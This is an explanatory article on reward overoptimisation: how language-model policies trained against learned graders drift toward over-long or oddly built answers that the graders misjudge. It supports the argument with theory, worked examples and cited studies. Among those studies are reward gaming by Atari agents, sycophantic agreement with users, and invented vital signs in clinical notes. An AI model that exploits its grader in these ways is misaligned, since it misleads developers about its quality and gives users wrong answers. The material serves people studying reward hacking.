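# How policies trained against learned graders exploit lengths and structures the graders cannot judge

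## What does it mean to optimise a policy against a learned grader?

A learned grader is a machine-learning model that scores another model's answers. Developers of large language models use learned graders in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model, called the policy, writes answers, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Simple rules can also score answers, but only where a program can verify the result, and they sometimes reject correct answers. For harder domains, developers have turned to models that judge correctness, according to *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026).

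A learned grader is reliable only on answers like those it was trained and tested on, which cover a limited range of lengths and forms. The policy can produce answers outside that range. If one of them scores well, training makes similar answers more common, whether or not they are good.

### The training loop

A round of training begins with a prompt, such as a mathematics problem. The policy samples one or more answers, the grader gives each a numerical score, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The next round starts from the adjusted policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against thinking of this as supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate a fixed set of answers) with a different loss function. The policy generates its own training data, so the answers it produces late in training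 may look little like the early ones.

Training maximises the grader's score, which is called the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality or correctness that the developers want the grader to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the two on a given answer the proxy gap. Nobody can directly compute the true reward for an essay, so experimenters approximate it with expert review, independent tests or a much stronger grader. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) asks researchers to state what this independent check measures and not to treat it as infallible.

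### Four kinds of grader

A reward model, in the narrow sense, learns from preference pairs. People, or another model, read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers then fit a scoring function r so that score differences predict the choices:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of two points means an 88 per cent chance of winning, and equal scores mean even odds. Graders fitted this way are usually language models with an extra linear layer that outputs one number, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). The fit uses only score differences between answers to the same prompt. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding a constant to every score for a prompt therefore changes nothing, so a high score does not certify that an answer is good in absolute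 terms. The label also does not record why one answer won. If a cautious, detailed answer beats a short one, the fit has to divide the credit between caution and length, and the available pairs may not determine the split.

A process reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning, while the graders above score the finished answer. This suits mathematics, since a solution can reach the right number through a false step. The step scores must then be converted into training signals for individual tokens, the word fragments a language model writes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, credits each token with the sum of the normalised scores of all steps that end at or after it. Credit therefore adds up over a long run of steps with above-average scores.

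A generative judge is a language model that grades by producing text. It writes a critique that ends with a verdict, or developers compute the score from the probability it assigns to a particular word. They may train a model as the judge or prompt a general-purpose one.

Such a judge can also apply a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that it marks as met or unmet. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of the criterion scores. For a question about a drug, a rubric might give five points for the correct dose, three for the main side effect and one for plain language. An answer that gives the correct dose in plain language but omits the side effect would earn six out of nine. Researchers increasingly replace fixed rubrics with ones that a model generates for each prompt (*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*,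 2026).

A rubric splits one large judgement into smaller ones, but a model still makes each one. Moderately sized models often struggle to follow complex grading instructions, so *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains the judge before using it. Several frontier models score sample answers against the rubric, and training rewards the judge for matching the median credit they give on each criterion, without supervising its free-form reasoning.

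### Best-of-N, KL divergence and GRPO

Best-of-N selection optimises against a grader without training the policy. It samples N answers from the policy and returns the one with the highest score. With a larger N, the samples include rarer answers, some of which the grader overrates.

The standard measure of how far optimisation has moved a policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. It is the average, over answers written by the new policy, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. A value of 3 means that the new policy's answers are, on a geometric average, about twenty times more likely than they were under the starting policy. Best-of-N moves the output distribution only a little by this measure. Wahi cites an upper bound of log N −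 (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, and it can turn an answer that the starting policy would almost never write into the standard reply.

Developers therefore commonly maximise the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Zhao derives the exact solution: an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is its proxy reward. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the grader overrates one by half a point. The overrated answer becomes 1.6 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 150 times as likely when β is 0.1.

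Many of the experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of answers (64 per question in the original work). Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and it determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that answer's probability. Suppose four answers score 6, 6, 6 and 10. The mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 1.73, so the last answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If the last answer is wrong but overrated by the grader, and the other three are sound, the update makes the wrong answer more likely and the sound ones less likely. When every answer in a group has the same score, *RePO* (2025) notes, all the advantages are zero and the optimisation signal fades, so a group whose answers all exploit the grader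 equally well does not move the policy back towards sound answers.

### Three graders and one long answer

Graders go wrong partly because they rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict correctness on the grader's training data without establishing it. A grader may learn a shortcut because it is easier to detect than correctness. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to assign high scores to answers containing apologies. Zhao's example is length. If annotators often reject terse answers for omitting qualifications, the number of words predicts fairly well which answer they prefer.

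An extrapolation blind spot is a kind of answer that a grader scores too highly and that falls outside the range on which developers trained or tested it. People easily confuse this with two other faults. Suppose three graders all accept a wrong 3,000-word solution to a mathematics problem. Their developers tested each grader on answers of up to 800 words. The invented figures below give each grader's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers of a given length that it accepts.

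| Reason for the mistake | 300 words | 700 words | 3,000 words | Same answer graded twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference for length | 4% | 10% | 45% | same verdict |
| Extrapolation blind spot | 4% | 4% | 45% | same verdict |
| Random noise | 10% | 10% | 10% | verdict may change |

The fixed preference operates inside the tested range, so comparing the 300-word and 700-word results reveals it. It rewards extra length from the first update onwards. The developers' test does not reveal the blind spot, which also does no harm in training while the policy keeps to short answers. The harm begins when the policy samples a few very long answers and the grader gives full marks to nearly half of the wrong ones. Random noise shows up when someone grades the same answer again. It favours no particular kind of answer, so its errors largely cancel over many updates, and it mainly slows learning.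 The same distinctions apply to structure. A grader may favour numbered steps everywhere, or it may judge ten steps well and fail at three hundred.

Real graders have a mix of these faults, and a mild fixed preference for longer answers can push a policy to write answers too long for the grader to judge. The size of an error matters less than which answers it favours. Wahi gives the example of a grader that adds the same constant to every true score. It is badly calibrated, but it does no damage because it still ranks all answers correctly.

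Noise in the preference labels can also do more harm than noise in the grading. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added random mistakes to the labels from which reward models learn, and the general relation they found between data, KL divergence and gain in true reward kept its form. But a trained reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so any mistakes it learned from noisy labels become fixed errors about particular answers, and optimisation can select for those errors.

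### The Atari result

Video games offered an early and unusually clean test because the true reward is the game's score. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. A reward model learned from comparisons between pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program with access to the game's reward made the comparisons instead of a human. The agent and the reward model normally trained together, so the comparisons kept including clips of the agent's latest behaviour. To test the learned reward, the researchers then froze the final reward model from the best run and trained a new agent against it from scratch.

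The new agent, trained against the finished reward model, did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had trained alongside a changing model, although a finished model ought to make the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The published training curves, one run for each of three games, show the predicted reward climbing while the game score collapses. The new agent had found behaviour that the frozen model rewarded too highly. A plausible explanation is that the model had fitted the first agent's play, and the new agent took routes that the comparisons had never covered. With live feedback, an annotator could mark such behaviour down once it became common, and Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the feedback was frozen. Under live feedback, the game score sometimes dipped temporarily while the predicted reward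 rose, especially with noisy labels.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, reproduced one of these curves as an example of reward gaming, in which an agent exploits an error in the reward function. They distinguished this from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. The Atari agents exploited the reward model's errors without interfering with how it ran.

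The two rewards also diverge in language models. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 scored answers, while the true reward stayed near zero and the answers grew longer. Unlike the Atari scores, the true reward did not fall, so the optimisation was wasted but did not make the model measurably worse.

### Why overoptimisation is different from overfitting

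Overoptimisation is the stage of training in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Aouad and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which the true reward at first grew with the square root of the KL divergence, then stalled or declined.

Overoptimisation differs from overfitting, though the names are easy to confuse. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples from the same source, so testing it on fresh examples exposes the problem. An overoptimised policy may still get high scores from the same grader on new prompts, because its way of exploiting the grader works on those prompts too. The gap is between the grader's score and the actual quality of the same answers, and more training prompts do not close it.

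Even a grader that is not overfitted may do excellently on fresh answers from the distribution it learned from and still fail on the policy's later ones. Zhao writes the error on a new distribution as the error on the old one plus a term for the change, whose size classical theories of generalisation do not address. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers is an inconsistent estimate for the updated policy, which means that it need not approach the right value however much data of the same kind one collects.

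More data of the same kind may help somewhat. In the model that Aouad and colleagues analyse, the KL divergence that a set of comparisons can support grows with the logarithm of their number, so ten times as many comparisons increase it by about 2.3 units. But their model gives every answer an independent quality, so it cannot represent a shortcut that many answers share, and more data of the same kind would help least against such shortcuts.

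Distance from the starting policy is an imperfect guide to the danger. Wahi points out that a policy can move a long way through answers that the grader judges accurately. It can also go wrong after a small move if the starting policy already gave an answer that the grader overrates fairly often.

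## Why can a grader that passes its tests fail on longer or differently built answers?

Developers usually test a grader on an audit distribution, a fixed set of answers whose quality they already know. Many procedures would give the right verdicts on that set and earn the same test score, but only some of them would still work on answers five times as long.

### A grader that inspects only twenty steps

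Suppose a hypothetical grader inspects only the first 20 steps of a solution and catches 95 per cent of the errors in them. If a 100-step solution contains one error at a random step, the error has a one-in-five chance of being in the inspected steps, so the grader catches it 0.2 × 0.95 = 19 per cent of the time. For solutions with one error, the false-positive rate (the share of flawed solutions the grader accepts) therefore rises from 5 per cent at 20 steps to 81 per cent at 100 steps. Tests on solutions of up to 20 steps could not distinguish this grader from one that inspects every step equally well.

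The grader may accept more than 81 per cent of a trained policy's wrong solutions. If all the policy's errors came after step 20, the grader would accept every wrong solution. Careless solutions are easier to catch. If five errors are scattered at random over 100 steps, the grader finds at least one about 66 per cent of the time.

Another invented grader reads every step but wrongly flags 1 per cent of correct steps, and it rejects any solution with a flagged step. It passes 82 per cent of correct 20-step solutions (0.99²⁰) and 37 per cent of correct 100-step solutions (0.99¹⁰⁰).

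| Steps in the solution | Grader that inspects 20 steps: chance of catching a single error | Grader with 1% false alarms: chance of passing a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 82% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 19% | 37% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 13% |

A grader that wrongly rejects long solutions and one that wrongly accepts them both become less accurate as length increases, but they affect training very differently. False rejections deprive sound long solutions of reward, which slows learning on problems that need them and may push the policy to pack its reasoning into fewer, larger steps. They don't give wrong answers an advantage, though. Wrong answers can exploit a grader only if it accepts too much, so developers need to know the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) at each length, which overall accuracy does not show.

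### How a network can fit short inputs without learning the rule

Real graders usually read the whole answer. Most are transformers, neural networks that pass all the tokens of an input through a fixed number of layers. Checking a derivation can mean tracking a quantity from beginning to end. A person would do this one step at a time, but a network with 40 layers cannot make thousands of successive updates in a single pass, so it needs a method that does much of the computation in parallel.

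An automaton is a simple machine that reads symbols one by one and moves between a fixed set of states. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can reproduce any automaton's behaviour on inputs of length T with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of T. The shortcut is to combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so 32 steps take five rounds and 100 steps take seven. For a large class of automata, a constant number of layers is enough regardless of T.

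"Shortcut" in their title means a computation with fewer successive stages than the automaton has steps. It can be exact up to a certain length, so it isn't necessarily a shortcut in the sense used so far. Both kinds of shortcut can pass a test on short inputs and fail on long ones.

Suppose a solution repeatedly multiplies an expression by −1, and the grader must judge whether the final sign is right. A step-by-step method keeps track of the current sign and works at any length. A parallel method counts all the sign changes at once, then looks up whether that number is even. If the training solutions had at most 12 sign changes, the grader has learned the look-up only for 0 to 12, and nothing in its training determines its output for 31. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on such synthetic tasks. Networks that fitted the training sequences lost accuracy on longer sequences and on those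 with a different mix of symbols. Unfamiliar positions in the text can cause further errors, and randomising positions during training is one proposed remedy.

The synthetic tasks vary the length of the sequence but keep the rule the same, so a step-by-step method would work on longer sequences without changes. These tasks are far simpler than judging a proof or an essay, however, so they show one way graders can fail but not how often real graders fail that way.

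Having enough layers would not solve the problem alone. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested BERT, an early transformer, on logic puzzles in which a model must decide whether a statement follows from given facts and if–then rules. They worked out by hand a set of weights with which BERT solves these puzzles correctly, so the network had the capacity. When they trained BERT on examples instead, it reached near-perfect accuracy on new puzzles generated in the same way but did much worse on puzzles from the same family generated differently.

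BERT had learned statistical regularities instead of learning to reason. One was the number of rules in a puzzle. More statements follow when there are more rules, so the count helps predict the answer. Zhang and colleagues argued that such regularities are inherent in reasoning problems and that removing all of them from the training data is infeasible. A grader could similarly learn to favor solutions that treat more cases separately, for example, if correct solutions in its training data tended to do so. These results concern how a problem is built, and the experiments did not test the effect of length.

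A generative judge can get round the limit on successive computation because each token it writes takes another pass through the network, and it can read back what it has written. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the fixed amount of computation used by graders that classify each step directly. They trained reasoning models on 1,000 written checks of mathematical solutions, which contained about 8,000 step labels. The resulting grader beat classifiers trained on roughly a hundred times as many mathematical labels, by 8 per cent on a sample of science questions and 4.5 per cent on a sample of programming problems.

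A judge that writes out its checks can run out of tokens before it reaches a verdict, though. When Khalifa and colleagues prompted a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model as a judge without this extra training, the checks that reached correct verdicts were mostly under 3,000 tokens long. Inaccurate checks clustered between 7,000 and 8,000 tokens, where the judge often looped or hit its limit without giving a verdict. These figures measure the judge's own text, and the experiment did not vary the length of the solutions. But a solution with many more steps needs more checking, so a token budget that is enough for short solutions may be too small for long ones. If the developers count a missing verdict as a pass, the judge will accept solutions it should reject.

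### Two reward models with the same test score

The way a grader computes its score can determine how it fails, even if the training data stay the same. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two graders built from the same language models. The explicit reward model is the usual kind, whose added linear layer scores the network's internal representation of the answer. The implicit reward model has no such layer. Its score for an answer y to a prompt x is

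β × ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π is the probability that the trained language model gives to the answer, π₀ is the probability before training, and β is a constant. An answer scores highly if training has made it more probable. Both graders learned from the same preference pairs with the same loss function.

After training on RewardMATH, a set of mathematical preference pairs, the explicit and implicit models both ranked 97 per cent of held-out pairs correctly. The researchers also tested them on mathematical pairs from the benchmark RewardBench, which they class as differing in surface form. Despite their equal held-out scores, the explicit models ranked 99 per cent of these pairs correctly and the implicit models 52 per cent, barely better than chance.

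Razin and colleagues explain the difference between explicit and implicit models by analyzing a single training update. An explicit model's score for an unseen answer rises if its internal representation of that answer is closer to the preferred answer's than to the rejected one's. These representations capture much of an answer's meaning, so the score of a paraphrase tends to rise with that of the preferred answer. An implicit model's update also depends on which tokens the paraphrase shares with the preferred answer, so it can lower the paraphrase's score for using a different but equally natural word at the same point. In a simplified case with one-token answers and frozen representations, they prove that an implicit model correctly ranks exactly half of all pairs of unseen tokens, however long it trains.

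The researchers also tested this on a deliberately easy task. The preferred answers agreed with a statement, the rejected ones disagreed, and there were only four wordings of each. Both the explicit and implicit models ranked the original wordings perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2 per cent, much worse than guessing. The implicit models now preferred the answer that expressed the wrong view in nearly every case.

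Razin and colleagues tested the rival explanation that implicit models do badly because they must learn to write correct answers, which is harder than recognising them. The test used Hamiltonian cycles, round trips that visit every point of a network exactly once. The implicit models learned to recognise correct answers without learning to write them. They ranked 99.3 per cent of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit models, but could not produce a single valid cycle.

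Explicit models are not more robust to every change. The figures below give ranking accuracy averaged over six language models with one to eight billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
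| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Other mathematical pairs | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on chat, the implicit models did better on mathematics and code. After training on mathematics, both kinds of model were close to chance on chat and code. The experiments vary wording and subject matter but not length, so they support the claim that graders fail on differently built answers but don't show whether length also causes failures.

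### What a guarantee against any answer would cost

Learning theory can define exactly what a good test result guarantees. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies a verifier that reads a solution one step at a time and outputs yes or no at each step. A learning algorithm picks the verifier from a set H of candidates. The paper uses the probably approximately correct (PAC) framework to work out how many training examples the algorithm needs for the chosen verifier to have an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

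The weaker of their two main guarantees covers solutions from the distribution that supplied the training examples. The examples carry perfect labels, including the position of the first error, and the researchers assume that one of the candidates is a perfect verifier. A candidate whose error rate is at least ε will judge m random examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Adding up this risk over all the candidates gives a sufficient number of examples:

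m = (1/ε) × ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) )

For a million candidate graders, an error rate of 5 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the guarantee requires about 370 labelled solutions. For infinite sets of candidates with limited flexibility, a similar formula applies, and the number required grows only with the logarithm of the maximum solution length. Covering longer solutions therefore takes few extra labels, but the guarantee extends to them only if the training distribution includes them.

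Using the verifier can itself lead to solutions that its guarantee doesn't cover. Balcan and colleagues describe a reasoning model that learns from the verifier that one of its steps is wrong, replaces the step, and keeps trying until the verifier accepts the result. This feedback moves the accepted solution outside the training distribution. A policy in reinforcement learning goes through a similar process over many updates.

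The stronger guarantee requires that, for most problems from a given distribution, the verifier accept no faulty solution, however it was produced. It therefore covers solutions unlike any in the training data, though the problems must still resemble the training problems.

If each problem has only a few correct solutions, about 370 training problems are again enough, but each requires much more information. The learner needs a complete list of the correct solutions and a finite list of possible reasoning steps. Each way of departing from a correct solution by one step becomes a negative example, so a problem with one correct 20-step solution and 1,000 possible steps yields nearly 20,000 of them. The verifier also has to reject valid reasoning that is missing from the list of correct solutions. This is a serious drawback for proofs in ordinary language, where the same argument can take many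 forms.

The learner needs many more examples if a problem can have many correct solutions and it sees only one of them, chosen at random. The proposed algorithm keeps every candidate verifier that accepts all the training examples, and it passes a new solution only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The perfect verifier is always among them, so the algorithm never passes a faulty solution, but it rejects some correct ones until it has eliminated enough of the overly strict candidates. The required number of examples grows with |H| instead of its logarithm. With the same million candidates, the bound in the proof is about 277 million examples if the verifier may reject more than 5 per cent of the correct solutions on at most 5 per cent of problems.

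Balcan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth in general. In a simple example, all possible solutions to one problem fall into a million groups, exactly one of which is faulty, and each candidate verifier rejects a different group. A correct example rules out only its own group as the faulty one, so after 250,000 examples, at least 750,000 groups could still be faulty. A verifier that has to accept half of the correct solutions must accept many of these remaining groups without evidence, and it accepts the faulty one with probability at least one in three.

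This is a worst case, and some sets of candidates are much easier. If each candidate allows a different subset of n axioms, the number of examples needed grows with n, even though there are 2ⁿ candidates. However, the assumption that the set contains a perfect verifier is doubtful when the verifier is a network with a fixed number of layers and solutions can be any length. The theorems do not predict the error rate of any particular reward model. But an ordinary held-out test supports the weaker guarantee at best, and training a policy requires a grader with something close to the stronger one.

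### Finding errors in long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, many more than the solutions in older tests of graders contain. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, built a benchmark, DeltaBench, from 1,236 chains of reasoning by three such models. The chains address problems in mathematics, programming, natural science and general reasoning, and run from 180 to 13,246 tokens, with an average of 4,418. The researchers used automatic checks to select chains that were likely to contain errors, and divided each chain into sections, 16 on average. Graduates in the relevant subjects then marked the sections that contained errors.

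The graders had to find every faulty section. On average, GPT-4 Turbo found 57 per cent of them (recall), and 37 per cent of the sections it flagged were faulty (precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 40.8 per cent, the highest of the prompted judges. The best process reward model scored 29.2 per cent, and a version of it with ten times as many parameters scored 26.4. Two of the process reward models scored about 3 per cent or less. These graders date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to what the strongest judges can do now.

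A score threshold chosen on shorter solutions may not work for long chains. He et al. considered it unreliable to reuse the thresholds that earlier benchmarks had set for process reward models, so they flagged any section that scored more than one standard deviation below the model's average on the new data. Researchers can make this adjustment when they have the whole test set, but during training a fixed threshold may become too lenient as the policy's answers change.

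The prompted judges did markedly worse on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. The process reward models did worse overall, but their performance varied less with length. He and colleagues attribute this to the models scoring sections one after another instead of judging the whole text at once. The stability applies to single sections, but a verdict on the whole solution combines many section scores, so it can still change with length, as in the example of the 1 per cent false alarms.

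DeltaBench does not isolate the effect of length. It did not control how long the reasoning models' chains were, and harder problems tend to produce longer chains, with more sections and possibly subtler errors. The kind of error also matters. DeepSeek-V3, one of the judges, had an F1 of 36 per cent on calculation errors and 23 per cent on strategy errors. A falling F1 could also mean either that the judges missed more errors or that they raised more false alarms, and only missed errors would help a wrong answer. A cleaner experiment would place the same error in the same solution and add correct steps around it.

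Weak error detection also limits graders that filter training data. In *RedStar*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on long chains of reasoning about 1,300 mathematics problems and tried to improve the data by removing chains with faulty steps. They extracted a compact solution from each chain, discarded solutions with wrong final answers, and used a verifier to look for the first error in the rest. The strict filter kept only solutions with no detected error, and the loose filter allowed up to two.

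Without a verifier, the trained model averaged 52.9 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks. With a 14-billion-parameter verifier, it averaged 53.1 under the strict filter and 52.7 under the loose one. With o1-mini, which Xu and colleagues considered the best available model for finding errors in reasoning steps, it averaged 51.5 under the strict filter and 52.7 under the loose one. They described the attempt as "a bitter failure". The differences are small enough to be chance, because one benchmark has only 30 problems and a single one moves the average by 0.67 points.

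They report that o1-mini struggled to find errors in solutions to the harder problems. They also suggest that long chains may contain fewer of the errors that a verifier looks for, in which case even a good filter would have little to remove. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and it did not vary length independently of difficulty. The verifiers read only the compact extracts, not the full chains, so the length of the text they checked cannot alone explain the disappointing result.

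## How does optimisation move answers to where the grader is wrong?

Developers tend to test a grader on the kinds of answers that the starting policy writes, so the grader misjudges few of the policy's answers at the start of training. Optimisation then changes how often the policy writes each kind of answer, and a kind that was too rare to affect the test results can come to dominate the output.

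### The policy that a KL penalty aims for

With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that maximises the training objective gives an answer y the probability

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀(y) is the answer's starting probability and r(y) is its proxy reward. Z is the sum of π₀ × e^(r/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Adding probability to an answer y changes the objective at the rate r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β. At the maximum, this rate is the same for every answer, because otherwise moving probability from an answer with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the objective. So ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) is r(y)/β plus a constant, which gives the formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation with a Lagrange multiplier. The result predates language models,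 and physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Under the formula, rare answers with high scores increase by the largest factor because they have the most room to grow. Suppose one kind of answer scores 5β more than everything else, so its weight is e⁵, or about 148, times as large. If it made up half of the output at the start, it ends at 99 per cent, so it only doubles. If it made up 0.1 per cent, it ends at 13 per cent, a 129-fold increase. The increase is the same whether the answer deserves its score or the grader overrates it. The developers may not know that the grader overrates the rare kind, because a test on 500 answers from the starting policy has a 61 per cent chance of containing no example of it.

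Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple case in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. The starting policy writes bad answers with a small probability ε. Good answers have a true reward of 0 and bad ones −1. The judge scores good answers correctly but gives bad ones a positive score γ. With ε = 1 per cent and γ = 1, the judge's mean squared error on the starting policy's answers is only 0.04, because 99 per cent of its scores are right. Yet at β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes bad answers 99.6 per cent of the time. Bad answers become the majority once β falls below about 0.22.

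They also computed the optimum for a real model and judge. A language model answered trivia questions after a user had said they believed a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. They allowed only the correct answer and the user's answer, so that they could apply the formula exactly. The model initially gave the wrong answer 3.1 per cent of the time. At the optimum for β = 0.25, it did so 37.7 per cent of the time.

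Actual training can also amplify a rare fault. In another of their experiments, a model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' conversations with patients, and a judge scored how complete the notes were. The researchers first had the judge's rubric revised using eight labelled notes from the starting model. After 128 training updates, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs had still risen from 1.6 to 19.8 per cent. The quality rating from a stronger language model fell from 0.651 to 0.563, though no physician checked the notes.

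When β is small, the exponential weights make errors at the top of the grader's scale matter much more than errors lower down. Zhao notes that as β approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that the starting policy can produce at all. Confusing bad answers with terrible ones does little harm, because both get almost no probability. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise trace overoptimisation to graders that cannot reliably distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones.

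### How far best-of-N can go

Best-of-N selection also favours the top of the grader's scale, but it can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was under the starting policy. An answer that outscores a fraction u of the starting policy's answers is selected only if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, so its probability is multiplied by N × u^(N−1). For an answer of median score and N = 16, this factor is about 0.0005.

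The KL divergence is the average of the factor's logarithm over the winning answers. The average of ln u among winners is −1/N, so the divergence is

ln N + (N − 1) × (−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This is exact if no two answers tie. A kind of answer that makes up 0.1 per cent of the samples and outscores everything else is chosen 1.6 per cent of the time when N = 16, but 63 per cent of the time when N = 1,000. A flaw in the grader that rarely affects the choice when N is small can therefore decide it most of the time when N is large.

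### A worked example with three kinds of answer

Suppose that on a hard problem, 0.1 per cent of the policy's answers are correct, 97.9 per cent are wrong and of normal length, and 2 per cent are wrong and over-long. The grader accepts 95 per cent of the correct answers, 5 per cent of the wrong answers of normal length, and 60 per cent of the wrong, over-long answers. In each round of an idealised training process, the share of each kind of answer grows or shrinks in proportion to how often the grader accepts it.

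In the first round, the shares of 0.1, 97.9 and 2 become 0.095, 4.895 and 1.2. Dividing each by their total, 6.19, gives new shares of 1.5, 79.1 and 19.4 per cent. Repeating the calculation gives the following table, in which accuracy is the share of the policy's current answers that the grader judges correctly.

| Round | Correct | Wrong, normal length | Wrong, over-long | Accepted | Grader's accuracy |
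|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 97.9% | 2.0% | 6% | 94% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 79.1% | 19.4% | 17% | 84% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 23.2% | 68.2% | 50% | 57% |
| 3 | 16.2% | 2.3% | 81.5% | 64% | 50% |
| 6 | 44.1% | 0.0% | 55.9% | 75% | 64% |
| 7 | 55.5% | 0.0% | 44.5% | 79% | 71% |

After three rounds, over-long answers make up about 82 per cent of the output, and the grader is right only half the time, although it has not changed. Its initial accuracy of 94 per cent came almost entirely from rejecting wrong answers of normal length, which the policy has nearly stopped writing.

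Over-long answers become the most common at first because they start out 20 times as common as correct ones. Each round multiplies the ratio of correct to over-long answers by 0.95/0.60, or 1.58, so correct answers take seven rounds to overtake them. The true reward rises throughout, so this is not overoptimisation, but developers who stop after round three will have a policy that mostly writes long, wrong answers.

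Now suppose the grader accepts 97 per cent of over-long answers instead of 60, which is only two percentage points above its rate for correct answers. Correct answers now never overtake over-long ones. In this small example of overoptimisation, the share of correct answers peaks at 4.5 per cent in round three and then halves about every 33 rounds, while the overall acceptance rate rises slowly towards 97 per cent.

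Correct answers become more common in a round only if the grader accepts them more often than it accepts wrong answers on average. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same condition for GRPO, which they model as natural selection among kinds of answer. When they randomly corrupted the rewards of a model learning to write Python, its accuracy rose if correct programs still passed more often than wrong ones and fell if they passed less often. They conclude that as long as correct answers pass more often, noise slows learning but does not change its eventual outcome.

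But their conclusion depends on the grader treating all wrong answers alike. In the 97 per cent version of the example, the false-positive rate over all wrong answers rises from 7 per cent before training to 96 per cent after three rounds, because only over-long wrong answers are left. That is above the 95 per cent acceptance rate for correct answers. The average rate before training therefore cannot rule out the grader later accepting wrong answers more often than correct ones.

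Even a separate false-positive rate for over-long answers may be too coarse. Suppose the 60 per cent rate is an average over two equally common types of over-long answer, one that the grader accepts 97 per cent of the time and another that it accepts 23 per cent. Repeated selection would then keep favouring the first type over correct answers indefinitely, so the recovery at round seven would not happen.

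### What the example leaves out

The example is a special case of the KL formula in which the score is the logarithm of the acceptance rate, β = 1, and each round takes the latest policy as its starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k such rounds lead to the same optimum as a single optimisation with β/k. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) calls this process "accumulated tilting" and links it to reward hacking in image generators. In practice, however, *Gradient Regularization* found that resetting the starting point gave a significantly higher true reward than using the equivalent smaller β, so the path that training takes matters as well as the optimum.

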